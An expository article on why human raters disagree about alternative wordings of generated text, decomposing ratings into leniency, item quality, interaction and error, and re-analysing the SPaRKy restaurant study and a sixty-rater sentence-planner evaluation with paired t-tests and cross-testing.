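# How raters differ in judging alternative wordings of generated text

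## Background: alternative wordings, ratings and the ways raters can differ

In natural language generation, computers produce text or speech from some other form of information, such as a table of wind speeds, a flight database or a typed request. Almost any piece of information has several acceptable wordings, and the people who score those wordings (raters) often disagree about which are good. Developers use these scores to compare and train systems, so the reasons for the disagreement matter. One rater may be stricter than another, two raters may prefer different kinds of sentence, or the same rater may score the same wording differently on different days for no identifiable reason.

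### From content to wording

Classical generators, built before neural networks took over the field, work in stages. Reiter (1996), in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, listed three tasks that almost all applied systems of the time performed. Content determination and text planning select and arrange the information to convey. Sentence planning distributes that information over sentences and adds the pronouns and connecting words that hold a text together. Realisation turns the plan into grammatical sentences. Other authors divide the work differently. Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, place the choice of words under sentence planning, and van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, list six steps. But all of them separate what to say from how to say it. The output of the realisation step, one particular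 wording of a given content, is also called a realisation.

The later stages can word the same plan in many ways. In one example, a caller wants to fly from Newark to Dallas on 1 September, and a flight-booking system has to confirm the two cities, the month and the day, and then ask for a departure time. Rambow, Rogati and Walker (2001) ran several sentence planners on this plan in *Evaluating a Trainable Sentence Planner for a Spoken Dialogue System*. The crudest planner gave every item its own sentence ("Going to Dallas. Leaving from Newark."). Another, which combined items at random, ended with "What time would you, traveling from Newark to Dallas, like to leave?" The better planners combined everything into a single ordinary question.

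The differences come from a few operations for joining clauses. A planner can link a clause about a flight's departure at 5 to one about its arrival at 9 with "and", turn one into a relative clause ("Your flight, which leaves at 5, arrives at 9"), or keep them as separate sentences. It can also merge two clauses that share a verb, or express a fact as an adjective, such as "nonstop". Four facts can be put in 24 orders, and with three ways of making each of the three joins, that gives 24 × 27 = 648 candidates without any changes in vocabulary. Even if nine in ten are ungrammatical or don't make sense, about 65 remain.

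### Generating many versions and ranking them

Writing rules that lead directly to the best wording is laborious, and from the 1990s some researchers instead had the program produce many versions and then rank them. *Generation that Exploits Corpus-Based Statistical Knowledge* (Langkilde and Knight, 1998) describes Nitrogen, a generator that stores the alternatives in a word lattice, a network in which every path from start to finish forms one sentence. Their companion paper, *The Practical Value of N-Grams in Generation* (1998), reports 155,764 paths for an input whose best wording was "I cannot betray their trust" and 11,664,000 for an input about visitors to Japan admiring Mount Fuji.

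Most of these paths are very poor sentences. A random one from the smaller lattice reads "Betrayal of an trust of them by me is not having a feasibility." The paths also don't all mean quite the same thing, because Nitrogen accepts inputs that leave tense or number unspecified. A plan about dogs and a bone can yield both "The dogs ate the bone" and "Dogs will eat a bone". Strictly, only wordings that keep the content fixed are alternative realisations, and a rater who prefers one of the dog sentences may be responding to the content.

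Nitrogen's ranker scored each path by how often its words and word pairs occurred in two years of the *Wall Street Journal*, without any human judgement of the sentences. Its results show the limits of relying on frequency. The top choice for the second input was "Visitors who came in Japan admire Mount Fuji", because "in Japan" is much more common in newspapers than "to Japan". Rambow and colleagues used human ratings instead. Their planner, SPoT, generated up to twenty versions of each of 100 system turns, two judges rated them all, and a learning algorithm identified which features of a sentence went with high ratings. A ranker trained this way generalises only as far as other people share its judges' tastes. If the two judges disagree, the ranker learns a compromise that may suit neither of them.

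A current language model assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt, so a program can draw many candidates from it and return the one with the highest score. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes this procedure, called best-of-N sampling. The scores come from a reward model, which developers often train on human preferences and which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, serves here as a reranker. Unlike sentences from a fixed flight plan, candidate answers to an open question usually differ in content as well as wording.

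### Scores and choices

The usual way to find out which candidates people like is to ask for a score from 1 to 5. Rambow and colleagues asked their raters how far they agreed that an utterance was "easy to understand, well-formed, and appropriate to the dialog context". This combines three qualities in one score, so two raters could differ merely because one cares more about clarity and the other about grammar. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 135 papers and found rating scales or Likert scales in 85 of them, with five points the most common length. Likert scales ask how far raters agree with a statement. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, detected Likert ratings in 13.8% of the papers with human evaluation from 2015 and in 28.7% of those from 2025.

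A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, and the size of each step may differ between raters. Averages and the common statistical tests assume that the steps are equal and the same for everyone. Amidei and colleagues counted 68 papers that treated their scales as having equal steps, and three of those papers gave a reason. The assumption is often harmless, but any analysis that adds and subtracts scores depends on it.

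The main alternative is to show a rater two texts and ask which is better. Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, argue that this is the easier task, since people attach different meanings to the points of a scale and some avoid its ends. However, it requires more trials. For weather forecasts from eleven sources, which make 55 pairs, Belz and Kow collected 1,210 comparisons, while an earlier experiment with scores had needed 484 trials.

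### What goes into a rating

Write $y_{ri}$ for the score that rater $r$ gives to item $i$, where an item is one realisation. It splits into five parts:

$$y_{ri} = \mu + a_r + b_i + g_{ri} + e_{ri}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean of the scores. The rater's leniency, $a_r$, is how much higher or lower this rater scores everything than the others do. The item's general quality, $b_i$, is how far above or below the average wording raters as a group place this one. The rater-by-item interaction, $g_{ri}$, is how much more or less this rater likes this item than leniency and general quality would predict. The random error, $e_{ri}$, is the part that would change if the same person scored the same item again. The formula is standard in psychology, and *Skewed Score* (2025) uses its first four terms to study how human and automatic graders score the output of language models.

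An invented example makes the terms concrete. Rosa and Tom each score three wordings of the same flight information:

- the "and" version: "Your nonstop flight leaves at 5 and arrives at 9."
- the "which" version: "Your nonstop flight, which leaves at 5, arrives at 9."
- the choppy version: "Your flight is nonstop. It leaves at 5. It arrives at 9."

| | "and" version | "which" version | choppy version | Rater's average |
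|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tom | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Item's average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3 |

The overall mean is 3. Rosa averages 2 and Tom 4, so their leniencies are −1 and +1. The "and" and "which" versions each have a general quality of +0.5, and the choppy version has −1. Rosa's expected score for the "which" version is therefore 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. She gave it 2, so her leftover is −0.5. Tom's expected score for it is 4.5 and he gave it 5, so his leftover is +0.5. For the "and" version, the leftovers are +0.5 for Rosa and −0.5 for Tom. For the choppy version, both are zero. Each leftover is the sum of interaction and random error.

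Note what the bottom row conceals. On average the "and" and "which" versions tie, although neither rater scored them equally.

Leniency is easy to find in real data. Raters of machine translations in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) often produced quite different spreads of scores for the same passages, apparently because an error that one of them considered minor was major to another. What leniency means is less clear. Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, point out that a person with high scores throughout may really like everything more, or may just use the scale differently. For the choice between wordings it makes no difference. Subtract one of a rater's scores from another and leniency cancels:

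$$y_{ri} - y_{rj} = (b_i - b_j) + (g_{ri} - g_{rj}) + (e_{ri} - e_{rj})$$

The same cancellation should happen when a rater compares two texts directly, and the experiments of Belz and Kow mostly support this. They had three kinds of text evaluated on two criteria each, once with scores and once with a slider between two texts. In five of the six cases, differences between evaluators accounted for less of the variation with the slider than with scores, and in four of those five the effect was no longer statistically significant. The exception was the fluency of Wikipedia passages, where these differences accounted for more of the variation with the slider. Evaluators compared every system's passage with a human-written original, so someone with an unusually strong preference for the originals would have marked all the systems down, as a strict rater does when scoring. The evidence is somewhat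 weakened because Belz and Kow recruited different people for the two methods when evaluating the Wikipedia passages and the weather forecasts.

Systematic disagreement consists of leniency and interaction, the differences between raters that would recur if the same people scored the same items again. Only interaction changes which wording is best for each rater. A system that serves both Tom and Rosa can ignore that Tom scores everything two points higher than Rosa, but it should give them different sentences if Tom likes relative clauses and Rosa does not.

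Interaction changes the order in which a rater ranks two versions only when it outweighs the gap in their general quality. In the example, both raters still rank the choppy version last because no leftover is big enough to move it up. Interaction can also arise without any difference in taste. Suppose one rater gives three items 2, 3 and 4, and another, who tends to use more extreme scores, gives them 1, 3 and 5. Both rank the items in the same order, but the difference in their scores counts as interaction under the formula, because leniency can only shift all of a rater's scores up or down by the same amount.

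### Telling taste from chance

The six scores in the table cannot show whether Rosa and Tom really differ over relative clauses. The mean uses up one of them, leniency another (Tom's is Rosa's with the sign reversed), general quality two and the interaction the last two, which leaves none for estimating random error. One could equally treat whatever the mean, leniency and general quality do not explain as random error and say that the interaction is zero. Adding raters or items does not solve the problem if each rater still scores each item only once. Statisticians say that the interaction and random error are confounded, and *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its design, which had one observation for each combination of conditions.

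One remedy is to collect the ratings again, because the first set alone can't show whether the differences left after allowing for Tom's generosity reflect taste. If Rosa repeats her 3, 2 and 1 a week later and Tom his 4, 5 and 3, those differences recur and look like taste. If Rosa instead gives 2, 3 and 1 and Tom 5, 4 and 3, Rosa's averages over the two sessions are 2.5, 2.5 and 1 and Tom's are 4.5, 4.5 and 3, so they differ only by Tom's two points of generosity.

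Researchers who study taste in art do this routinely. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, and then rate them all again a week later. They divided up the variation with a mixed-effects model, a regression that treats raters and items alike as samples from larger populations. Among the women whom they told to follow their own taste, the shares were as follows (small effects of the session make up the rest):

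| Source of variation | Paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| General quality of the item | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Rater-by-item interaction | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Leniency | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Random error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

With a single session, interaction and error could not have been separated. Together they would have made up about 69% of the variance for the paintings and 44% for the faces, with no way to tell how much of that was taste. These percentages do not apply to sentences, but the same design of repeated sessions can be used to study them.

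When raters score the same item twice, they may remember their first score and repeat it, so that chance variation in that score is mistaken for taste. Lavan and Sutherland collected both ratings in one sitting of five to ten minutes, and showed every item once before repeating any. Waiting a week makes raters less likely to remember their scores, but if a rater's taste changes in the meantime, the analysis will count the change as error.

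The other remedy does not require repeated ratings. If Rosa dislikes relative clauses, she should also give lower scores to new sentences that contain them, so one can fit a model to her scores for some sentences and test it on her scores for new ones. Random error in the old scores does not help predict the new scores. The model must predict Rosa's new scores better than a model fitted to Tom's scores, or to the average of the two, because any model that has learned what everybody likes will predict hers fairly well. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because Rosa's taste may be steady but depend on something left out of the model, such as rhythm. Walker, Stent and colleagues (2007) used this method in *Individual and Domain Adaptation in Sentence Planning for Dialogue* with two users who had rated restaurant recommendations.

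## Two users rate the same restaurant recommendations

The restaurant texts came from MATCH, a dialogue system that helped people find places to eat in New York. One part of MATCH chose which restaurants and which facts to mention. A sentence planner called SPaRKy (Sentence Planning with Rhetorical Knowledge) then produced alternative wordings and ranked them. Walker and colleagues had two users, A and B, score these alternatives. They trained one ranking model on A's scores and another on B's, and tested each on both users' scores.

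### The texts and the ratings

SPaRKy starts from a content plan. The plan for a restaurant called Chanpen Thai contains one claim, that it has the best overall quality of the selected restaurants, and four supporting facts: it serves Thai food, the food is good, the service is good and the price is 24 dollars. The plan doesn't specify the order of these five items or how to connect them. SPaRKy groups related items, so that a comparison doesn't keep jumping between restaurants, and then joins them two at a time with randomly chosen operations. Some are the usual ways of joining clauses, such as merging them or making one a relative clause. Others reduce a clause to a "with" phrase ("a Thai restaurant, with good service") or add a connective such as "since", "however" or "on the other hand".

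The random choice favours merging, relative clauses and "with" phrases because Walker and colleagues assumed people would prefer them. A hand-written dictionary supplies the wording of each fact, so the users could disagree about order, grouping and connecting words, but hardly about vocabulary.

There were three tasks: recommending one restaurant, comparing two, and comparing three or more. For each task Walker and colleagues took 30 content plans and had SPaRKy produce up to 20 versions of each. They added one text per plan from an older program, which filled in hand-written templates. This came to 1,830 texts. (The exact number is slightly uncertain. Nakatsu (2008), in *Learning Contrastive Connectives in Sentence Realization Ranking*, counted 1,756 texts from SPaRKy alone, which would make 1,846 with the templates, and correspondence with the original authors did not explain the difference.)

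Users A and B were the paper's first two authors, Marilyn Walker and Amanda Stent, neither of whom had programmed the template generator or the part of SPaRKy that produces the alternatives. They scored every text from 1 to 5 in one-hour sessions, several hours a day, over a week, and never discussed their scores. Their instructions were to look at all 21 texts for a plan before scoring any, to try to use the whole scale, and to score spontaneously, without repeatedly changing their scores.

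The users read all the versions before scoring them, so each score reflects a comparison with other wordings of the same content, which suits a study of preference orders. However, each user scored each text only once, so the data contain no direct measure of random error. Evidence that the users differ in taste has to come from how well their scores can be predicted.

Authors who rate their own system's output might, even unintentionally, produce the result they hope for. In this case, the ratings probably existed before anyone asked whether the two users differed. Stent, Prasad and Walker evaluated SPaRKy in 2004, in *Trainable Sentence Planning for Complex Information Presentation in Spoken Dialog Systems*, using scores from "two expert judges". They averaged the two judges' scores and reported the same means for the template texts as the 2007 paper. The first report that individual models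 outperform group models came a year later, in *Learning to personalize spoken generation for dialogue systems* (Mairesse and Walker, 2005).

### How the ranker learns from scores

SPaRKy's ranker uses RankBoost, an algorithm that Freund, Iyer and colleagues tested on web search and film recommendations in *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (2003). The ranker learns from pairs of texts. If a user gives version 8 of the Chanpen Thai recommendation a 4 and version 6 a 1, the training data contain the ordered pair (8, 6), which records only that the user preferred version 8. The data include such a pair for every two versions of the same plan that the user scored differently, and no other pairs.

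Next, a program describes each version by a long list of features. It counts words and short sequences of words, the order of the facts, and fragments of the tree that records how SPaRKy joined them. A threshold turns each count into a yes-or-no indicator $h_s(x)$. One indicator, for example, is 1 if the claim is the first item in version $x$'s tree and 0 otherwise. Each indicator has a weight $\alpha_s$, and a version's ranking score is the sum of the weights of the indicators that apply to it:

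$$F(x) = \sum_s \alpha_s h_s(x)$$

The ranking error is the share of pairs that these scores put in the wrong order. If $T$ is the set of pairs $(x, y)$ in which the user preferred $x$, then

$$\text{ranking error} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } T \text{ with } F(x) \le F(y)}{\text{number of pairs in } T}$$

All weights start at zero. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the single weight whose change would reduce the error most. The result is a list of weighted rules that a person can read.

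Because only the order within each pair counts, neither leniency nor a habit of using more extreme scores changes the pairs. Freund and colleagues wanted this property because film viewers "often use completely different ranges of scores to express identical preferences". If A's model and B's model differ, the reason must be a difference in preference order or random error. (A small complication is that a rater who uses fewer points on the scale produces more ties, and so fewer pairs.)

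### Testing each model on the other user

Walker and colleagues trained each model on a random 90% of the texts and tested it on the remaining 10%. They did this ten times and averaged the results. They also trained a third model on the mean of the two users' scores. The table shows each model's ranking error on each set of scores, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Scores tested | A's model | B's model | Averaged model |
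|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | A's | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| | B's | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| | Mean of both | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Comparison of two | A's | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| | B's | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| | Mean of both | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Comparison of three or more | A's | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| | B's | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| | Mean of both | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

For recommendations, each user's own model misorders 17% of the pairs, and the other user's model misorders 52%, which is no better than guessing. Walker and colleagues take the 52% as a sign that the differences are not random noise. The two figures together are convincing evidence of this, because they show that user A's scores can be predicted from A's other scores but not from user B's. The 52% alone would not be enough, because B's model would also do no better than guessing if A had assigned scores at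 random, but then A's own model would fail too.

An error of 0.52 means that the preferences A and B share and the ones on which they conflict roughly cancel out, not that their tastes are opposite. If A's preferences were the reverse of B's, B's model would misorder about 83% of A's pairs, because it orders 83% of B's correctly.

The results are quite different for comparisons, where the other user's model misorders 23% to 30% of the pairs. This is worse than the 11% to 16% for the user's own model but much better than guessing, so A and B agree on much of what makes a comparison good.

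The two users agreed in marking down the misuse of "however". Nakatsu printed some versions of a two-restaurant comparison with their mean scores. "Sonia Rose has very good decor. However, Bienvenue has decent decor" averaged 1, while the reverse order ("Bienvenue has decent decor. However, Sonia Rose has very good decor") averaged 5. A mean of 1 or 5 is only possible if both users gave that score. According to Nakatsu, "however" makes the reader expect the more important clause to follow, so it sounds odd before the worse restaurant. SPaRKy chose connecting words at random and often made this mistake. Across both kinds of comparison, texts with more contrastive connectives tended to score lower. Recommendations contain no contrastive connectives, only "and", "since" and "because". This may partly explain why the users agreed less about recommendations, which had fewer obvious errors for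 both to mark down.

The averaged model is always worse for each user than that user's own model. The difference is only 2 to 5 percentage points for comparisons, but for recommendations it is 12 points for A and 10 for B. Even when judged against the averaged scores, the averaged model misordered 20% of recommendation pairs, significantly more than the 17% that each individual model misordered for its own user. Walker and colleagues suggest that contradictory feedback is harder to learn. This is plausible, but averaging also creates half-points, and a pair scored 3 and 3.5 is likely to be harder to order than one scored 3 and 4.

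An individual model's error fell to about 0.20 with around 120 scored texts. Walker and colleagues doubted that ordinary users would score even that many, and suggested showing new users only the texts that best distinguish existing users from one another.

Cross-testing doesn't show how long the preferences last. Both users did all their scoring within a week. Someone who decides at the start to mark down long sentences joined by "and" can apply that rule all week, and a model will predict the resulting scores well. Walker and colleagues would have had to collect a second set of scores some months later to find out whether these were lasting tastes or rules of thumb adopted for a tedious job.

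### What the models learned about two versions

User A preferred version 8 of the Chanpen Thai recommendation, while user B preferred version 6. Version 6, which A rated 1 and B rated 4, is a single sentence. It opens with the claim, "Chanpen Thai has the best overall quality among the selected restaurants", and gives the facts after "since": the cuisine "with good service", then the price, then the food quality, joined by "and". Version 8, which A rated 4 and B rated 2, has four short sentences. It begins "Chanpen Thai is a Thai restaurant, with good food quality", then gives the service, the price and the claim a sentence each, with the claim last.

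The rules RankBoost chooses depend heavily on which texts are in the training set, so a single run is a poor guide to a user's preferences. Walker and colleagues therefore trained each model 50 times, each time on a random half of the versions of every plan, and kept the 100 features with the largest average weights. To analyze the rules, they used only features of the trees, which are easier to interpret. With these features, A's model had 109 rules and B's had 90. The table shows some of the rules they published for recommendations. A dash means that no such rule was published for that user.

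| Feature of the version | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim comes first | – | +0.47 |
| Claim comes first, followed by cuisine | – | +0.50 |
| Claim has its own sentence | +0.68 | – |
| Food quality comes first | +0.60 | – |
| Food quality comes first, followed by cuisine | +0.46 | – |
| Joins with "and" cover at least 2.8 items on average | −0.27 | +0.52 |
| "With" phrase attached to the neighbourhood | −1.26 | −0.50 |

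Version 6 starts with the claim, then gives the cuisine, and its joins cover three items on average. These three features add 1.49 to its score in B's model. In A's model, the same joins lower its score, and it gets none of the three bonuses for food quality or a separate claim. Version 8 gets all three bonuses, which add 1.74 to its score in A's model. In B's model, it loses points under four rules against joining facts with a full stop, with weights from −0.26 to −0.71.

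The users share some preferences. Both models penalise sentences that attach a "with" phrase to the neighbourhood, such as "Mont Blanc is located in Midtown West, with very good service". But B's model also has a strong general penalty for relative clauses, while A's rewards merged clauses.

The averaged model includes both B's rule for starting with the claim (+0.50) and A's rule for starting with food quality (+0.32), although no text can do both. It ranked version 8 second among ten published versions of the recommendation, even though B gave that version a score of 2.

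Walker and colleagues argue that the models differ in interpretable ways, so the differences must be "true individual differences, and not random noise". This argument is weaker than the one from cross-testing. Every feature describes wording or structure, so even a model fitted to random scores would consist of readable rules. Training 50 times shows that a rule does not depend on one particular selection of texts, but all 50 runs used the same scores for the same 30 plans, so any random error in those scores was present in every run.

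The rules are also harder to interpret than they look. A's model gives higher scores to versions with food quality first and cuisine second. Version 8 fits this rule even though its text mentions Thai food before good food, because the rule refers to the order in SPaRKy's tree. When SPaRKy makes a "with" phrase, it turns the clause containing "has" into the phrase and attaches it to the other clause, so food quality can come first in the tree but second in the sentence. The summary that A likes to hear about food quality first is therefore not quite right for this example. Walker and colleagues also conclude that A dislikes "with" phrases, but the largest positive weight among A's published rules (+0.71) is for a "with" phrase attached to the verb "have".

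The rules are most useful as hypotheses. If B wants the claim first, B should score a new recommendation higher when the claim moves to the front and nothing else changes. SPaRKy's random versions rarely isolate a single change. Versions 6 and 8, for example, differ in the position of the claim, the order of the facts, the number of sentences and the connecting words.

### Which generator is better depends on the rater

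The template program gives a direct test of whether the disagreement matters in practice. It used templates written specifically for restaurants and produced one text per plan. Walker and colleagues compared each user's scores for these texts with the same user's scores for the versions that the user's own model ranked highest.

| Task | A: SPaRKy | A: template | B: SPaRKy | B: template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
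| Recommendation | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Comparison of two | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Comparison of three or more | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

For comparisons of two restaurants, A scored the template 0.4 points higher than SPaRKy, and B scored it 1.3 points lower. B's difference was significant (t = 7.7, p < .001) and A's was not (t = 2.3, p = .07 after adjustment for the number of tests). For comparisons of three or more, A significantly preferred the template and B had no significant preference. For recommendations, no differences were significant.

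Leniency cannot explain the reversal, since each comparison is between two scores from the same person. The two users' score differences point in opposite directions and are 1.7 points apart, about seven times the standard error that the published t values imply if the users' scores are independent. That gap is evidence that A and B differ, which a significant result for B and a non-significant one for A would not show by themselves.

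The tests are less precise than they look. Each used 60 pairs of scores from only 30 content plans, apparently because the ranker picked one version from each half of a plan's alternatives, and both versions were compared with the same template text. In the worst case, this inflates t by a factor of about 1.4. After a correction of that size, B's preference for SPaRKy would still be clear (t would fall from 7.7 to about 5.4), but A's preference for the template in longer comparisons might not be (t would fall from 3.4 to about 2.4).

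Averaging the scores hid the raters' disagreement about the two-restaurant template. A liked it, giving it 4.2 on average, but B disliked it. Both the 2004 and the 2007 paper concluded from the mean score of 3.6 that the raters evidently did not like it. A developer who saw only the averages would have replaced a template that suited one of the two users.

A gave the template recommendations 3.9 on average, at least as high as the versions from A's own model. This also casts some doubt on one of the learned rules, because the template always puts the claim first, which Walker and colleagues suggest may not be effective for A. In the published example, the template also states the claim in its own sentence and then merges two facts ("good decor and good service"), both of which A's model scores highly. Perhaps A cares more about whether the claim has its own sentence than about where it appears.

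### Two people as a proof of concept

Walker and colleagues say that two individuals provide only "a proof-of-concept argument", and they hoped that others would test a larger population. The 600 recommendation texts make the estimates of A's and B's preferences fairly precise, and the study shows that two careful raters can differ in predictable ways about how to word the same content. But it covers only one pair of raters, so it gives no estimate of how common such differences are or how large they usually are. Both raters were also specialists in language generation, who may hold firmer views on relative clauses than most people looking for a restaurant.

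Howcroft, Nakatsu and White (2013), in *Enhancing the Expression of Contrast in the SPaRKy Restaurant Corpus*, later had 36 crowd workers from outside the field rate the naturalness of 174 of the same texts on a seven-point scale. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of scores put every pair of texts in the same order and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. Tau was only 0.28 between A and B, which would mean they put 64% of pairs in the same order if there were no ties. Tau was 0.31 between the crowd's average and the average of A and B.

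Howcroft and colleagues concluded that crowd workers were at least as reasonable a choice of rater as the two experts. The result also suggests that A and B together were not very unusual raters, although the crowd judged naturalness and A and B judged overall quality. But averaging the crowd workers' ratings hides whether they disagreed with each other as A and B did. Walker and colleagues based their evidence that such differences are widespread on a statistical test of older ratings by sixty users and a paired test of A's and B's own scores (t = 17.4).

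## What the statistical tests show, for two users and for sixty

The paired test compares the scores that A and B each gave to 600 recommendation texts. Walker and colleagues took its result (t = 17.4, p < 0.001) as evidence that the two sets of scores come from different distributions. This result and the test on sixty users led them to suggest that planners fitted to individuals might be very useful.

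The paired test is good evidence that one user scored higher than the other, but not that they preferred different wordings. The test on sixty users probably did concern preferences, but the paper reports it so briefly that readers have to infer what it tested, and the preferences it implies are small.

### What a paired t-test compares

For each text $i$, subtract B's score from A's to get a difference $d_i$. With $n$ texts, the test statistic is

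$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean of the differences and $s_d$ their standard deviation. The denominator estimates how much the mean would vary by chance from one sample of $n$ texts to another. If A and B had the same average in the long run, t would fall between about −2 and 2 in 95% of large samples.

The five-part formula for a rating shows what this measures. When two raters score the same item, subtraction removes the item's general quality and leaves

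$$d_i = (a_A - a_B) + (g_{Ai} - g_{Bi}) + (e_{Ai} - e_{Bi})$$

Over many items the interaction terms average out to zero, because any nonzero average would count as leniency. The random errors average out too, so $\bar d$ estimates $a_A - a_B$, the difference in leniency. The interaction affects the result only through $s_d$. The more two raters disagree about which texts are better, the more the differences between their scores vary and the smaller t becomes, so differences in taste make the paired t-test less likely to give a significant result.

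A large t also doesn't necessarily mean a large gap, since t grows with the number of texts. Dividing t by √n gives a standardised difference, the mean difference as a multiple of $s_d$. *Crossing effects in the tactile temporal order judgment task*, a meta-analysis of touch experiments, lists this conversion among its ways of recovering the standardised difference from incomplete reports. For A and B it gives 17.4/√600, or about 0.71. If the differences followed a bell curve, the more generous user would have scored about 76% of the texts higher than the other user did.

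The paper does not report the two averages behind the test or which user's was higher, but other results clearly indicate that it was B's. B scored the template program's recommendations higher than A did (4.5 against 3.9 on average). The best available version of each plan, judged by each user's own scores, averaged 4.7 for B and 3.9 for A.

The result of 17.4 therefore shows that B scored recommendations more generously than A. A ranker trained on pairs discards this difference, so the result gives no reason to build separate planners for A and B. The evidence for separate planners comes from cross-testing.

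### Ten versions of one recommendation

The ten published versions of the Chanpen Thai recommendation show how badly the paired test can mislead. The table lists them in the paper's order, with the scores from A and B. It also includes an invented rater, C, who scores every version one point lower than B, except version 7, which they score the same.

| Version | A | B | A − B | C (invented) | B − C |
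|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 2.8 | 3.4 | −0.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The ten differences between A and B have a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.78. Dividing 1.78 by √10 gives a standard error of 0.56, so t = −0.6/0.56, or about −1.07. With 9 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of differences, because estimating the mean uses one), t would have to be beyond ±2.26 to be significant at the 5% level. Here p is about 0.31, so the test finds no significant difference between A and B.

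Yet the two users mostly disagree. The correlation between their scores is about −0.58. Ten versions make 45 pairs, and both users have a preference in 28 of them. Their preferences are opposite in 23 of those 28. They agree on the other five, preferring version 7 to 6, version 1 to 5, and version 2 to 3, 5 and 10. B's favourite is version 7, which A scores 2.

The negative correlation is part of the reason why t is so small. If the two users had kept the same averages and spreads but their scores had correlated at +0.58, t would have been about −2.06, almost twice as large. (Walker and colleagues chose these versions to illustrate disagreement, and they are not typical. Across all the recommendations, the cross-testing results suggest that the two preference orders are roughly unrelated, not reversed.)

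B and C put the ten versions in exactly the same order, ties included, so any planner that suited one would suit the other. But the differences between their ratings have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of only 0.32, which gives t = 9.0 and p < 0.001. If C had also given version 7 a 4, every difference would equal 1, the standard deviation would be zero, and t would be infinite.

So the test finds a highly significant difference between two raters who could share a planner and no difference between two who could not.

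### Thirty plans and two people

The formula for t also treats the 600 differences as independent. As in the template comparisons, though, they come from only 30 content plans, here with 20 versions each. If B was feeling generous when rating one plan, all 20 differences for that plan would shift together.

How much this inflates t depends on the correlation between differences within a plan. If that correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of $1 + 19\rho$, and t shrinks by the square root of that factor. A correlation of 0.1 would reduce t from 17.4 to about 10.2. In the worst case, all 20 versions of a plan would show the same difference, leaving only 30 independent observations. Then t would be 3.9, which is still significant (p < 0.001 with 29 degrees of freedom). The actual data must be far from that extreme, because the differences for Chanpen Thai alone run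 from −3 to 2. The conclusion that B is more generous than A therefore holds. Averaging the differences within each plan and testing the 30 averages is a simple way to avoid the problem.

No correction of this kind can extend the result to other people. *To transform or not to transform*, a methods paper on reaction times, explains that to find out whether an effect holds beyond the units in a study, you have to treat those units as a sample and estimate how much they vary. The 600 texts are a reasonable sample of the recommendations SPaRKy can produce, so the test supports predictions about how A and B would score more of them. But A and B are a sample of only two people, and having them score more texts would not make that sample larger.

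Significance is also easy to reach here, because hardly any two people have exactly the same average, and with enough texts the test will detect the gap. With 600 texts, a gap between A and B one seventh as large would still have given a t of about 2.5 and a p below 0.05.

### Sixty colleagues rate a travel system

Conclusions about people in general require more than two raters. Rambow and colleagues had sixty, all coworkers who had taken no part in the research. Each read five real dialogues with AMELIA, a telephone travel-planning system from AT&T Labs. At 20 points in these dialogues, the raters saw AMELIA's actual turn, which came from hand-written templates, and versions of the same turn from five sentence planners: SPoT, two planners with hand-written rules, and two crude baselines. They scored each version from 1 to 5. All of them finished within half an hour, which leaves at most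 about 15 seconds per text if every point offered six different texts.

Each system received 1,200 ratings, one from each of 60 people at each of 20 points. The journal version of the study, *Training a sentence planner for spoken dialogue using boosting* (2002), reports the results to two decimal places and adds a seventh set of texts, the versions that SPoT's two judges had scored highest.

| Source of the texts | Mean score | Standard deviation |
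|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates | 3.94 | 1.11 |
| SPoT | 3.88 | 1.27 |
| The two judges' favourites | 3.76 | 1.29 |
| Rules, confirmation before question | 3.50 | 1.43 |
| Rules, question before confirmation | 3.38 | 1.43 |
| One sentence per item | 3.01 | 1.22 |
| Random combination | 2.66 | 1.45 |

Rambow and colleagues analysed the scores with a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the variation between the systems' averages with the variation of individual scores around those averages. They found significant differences between systems. In follow-up comparisons, SPoT did not differ significantly from the templates, and it scored higher than both rule-based planners and both baselines.

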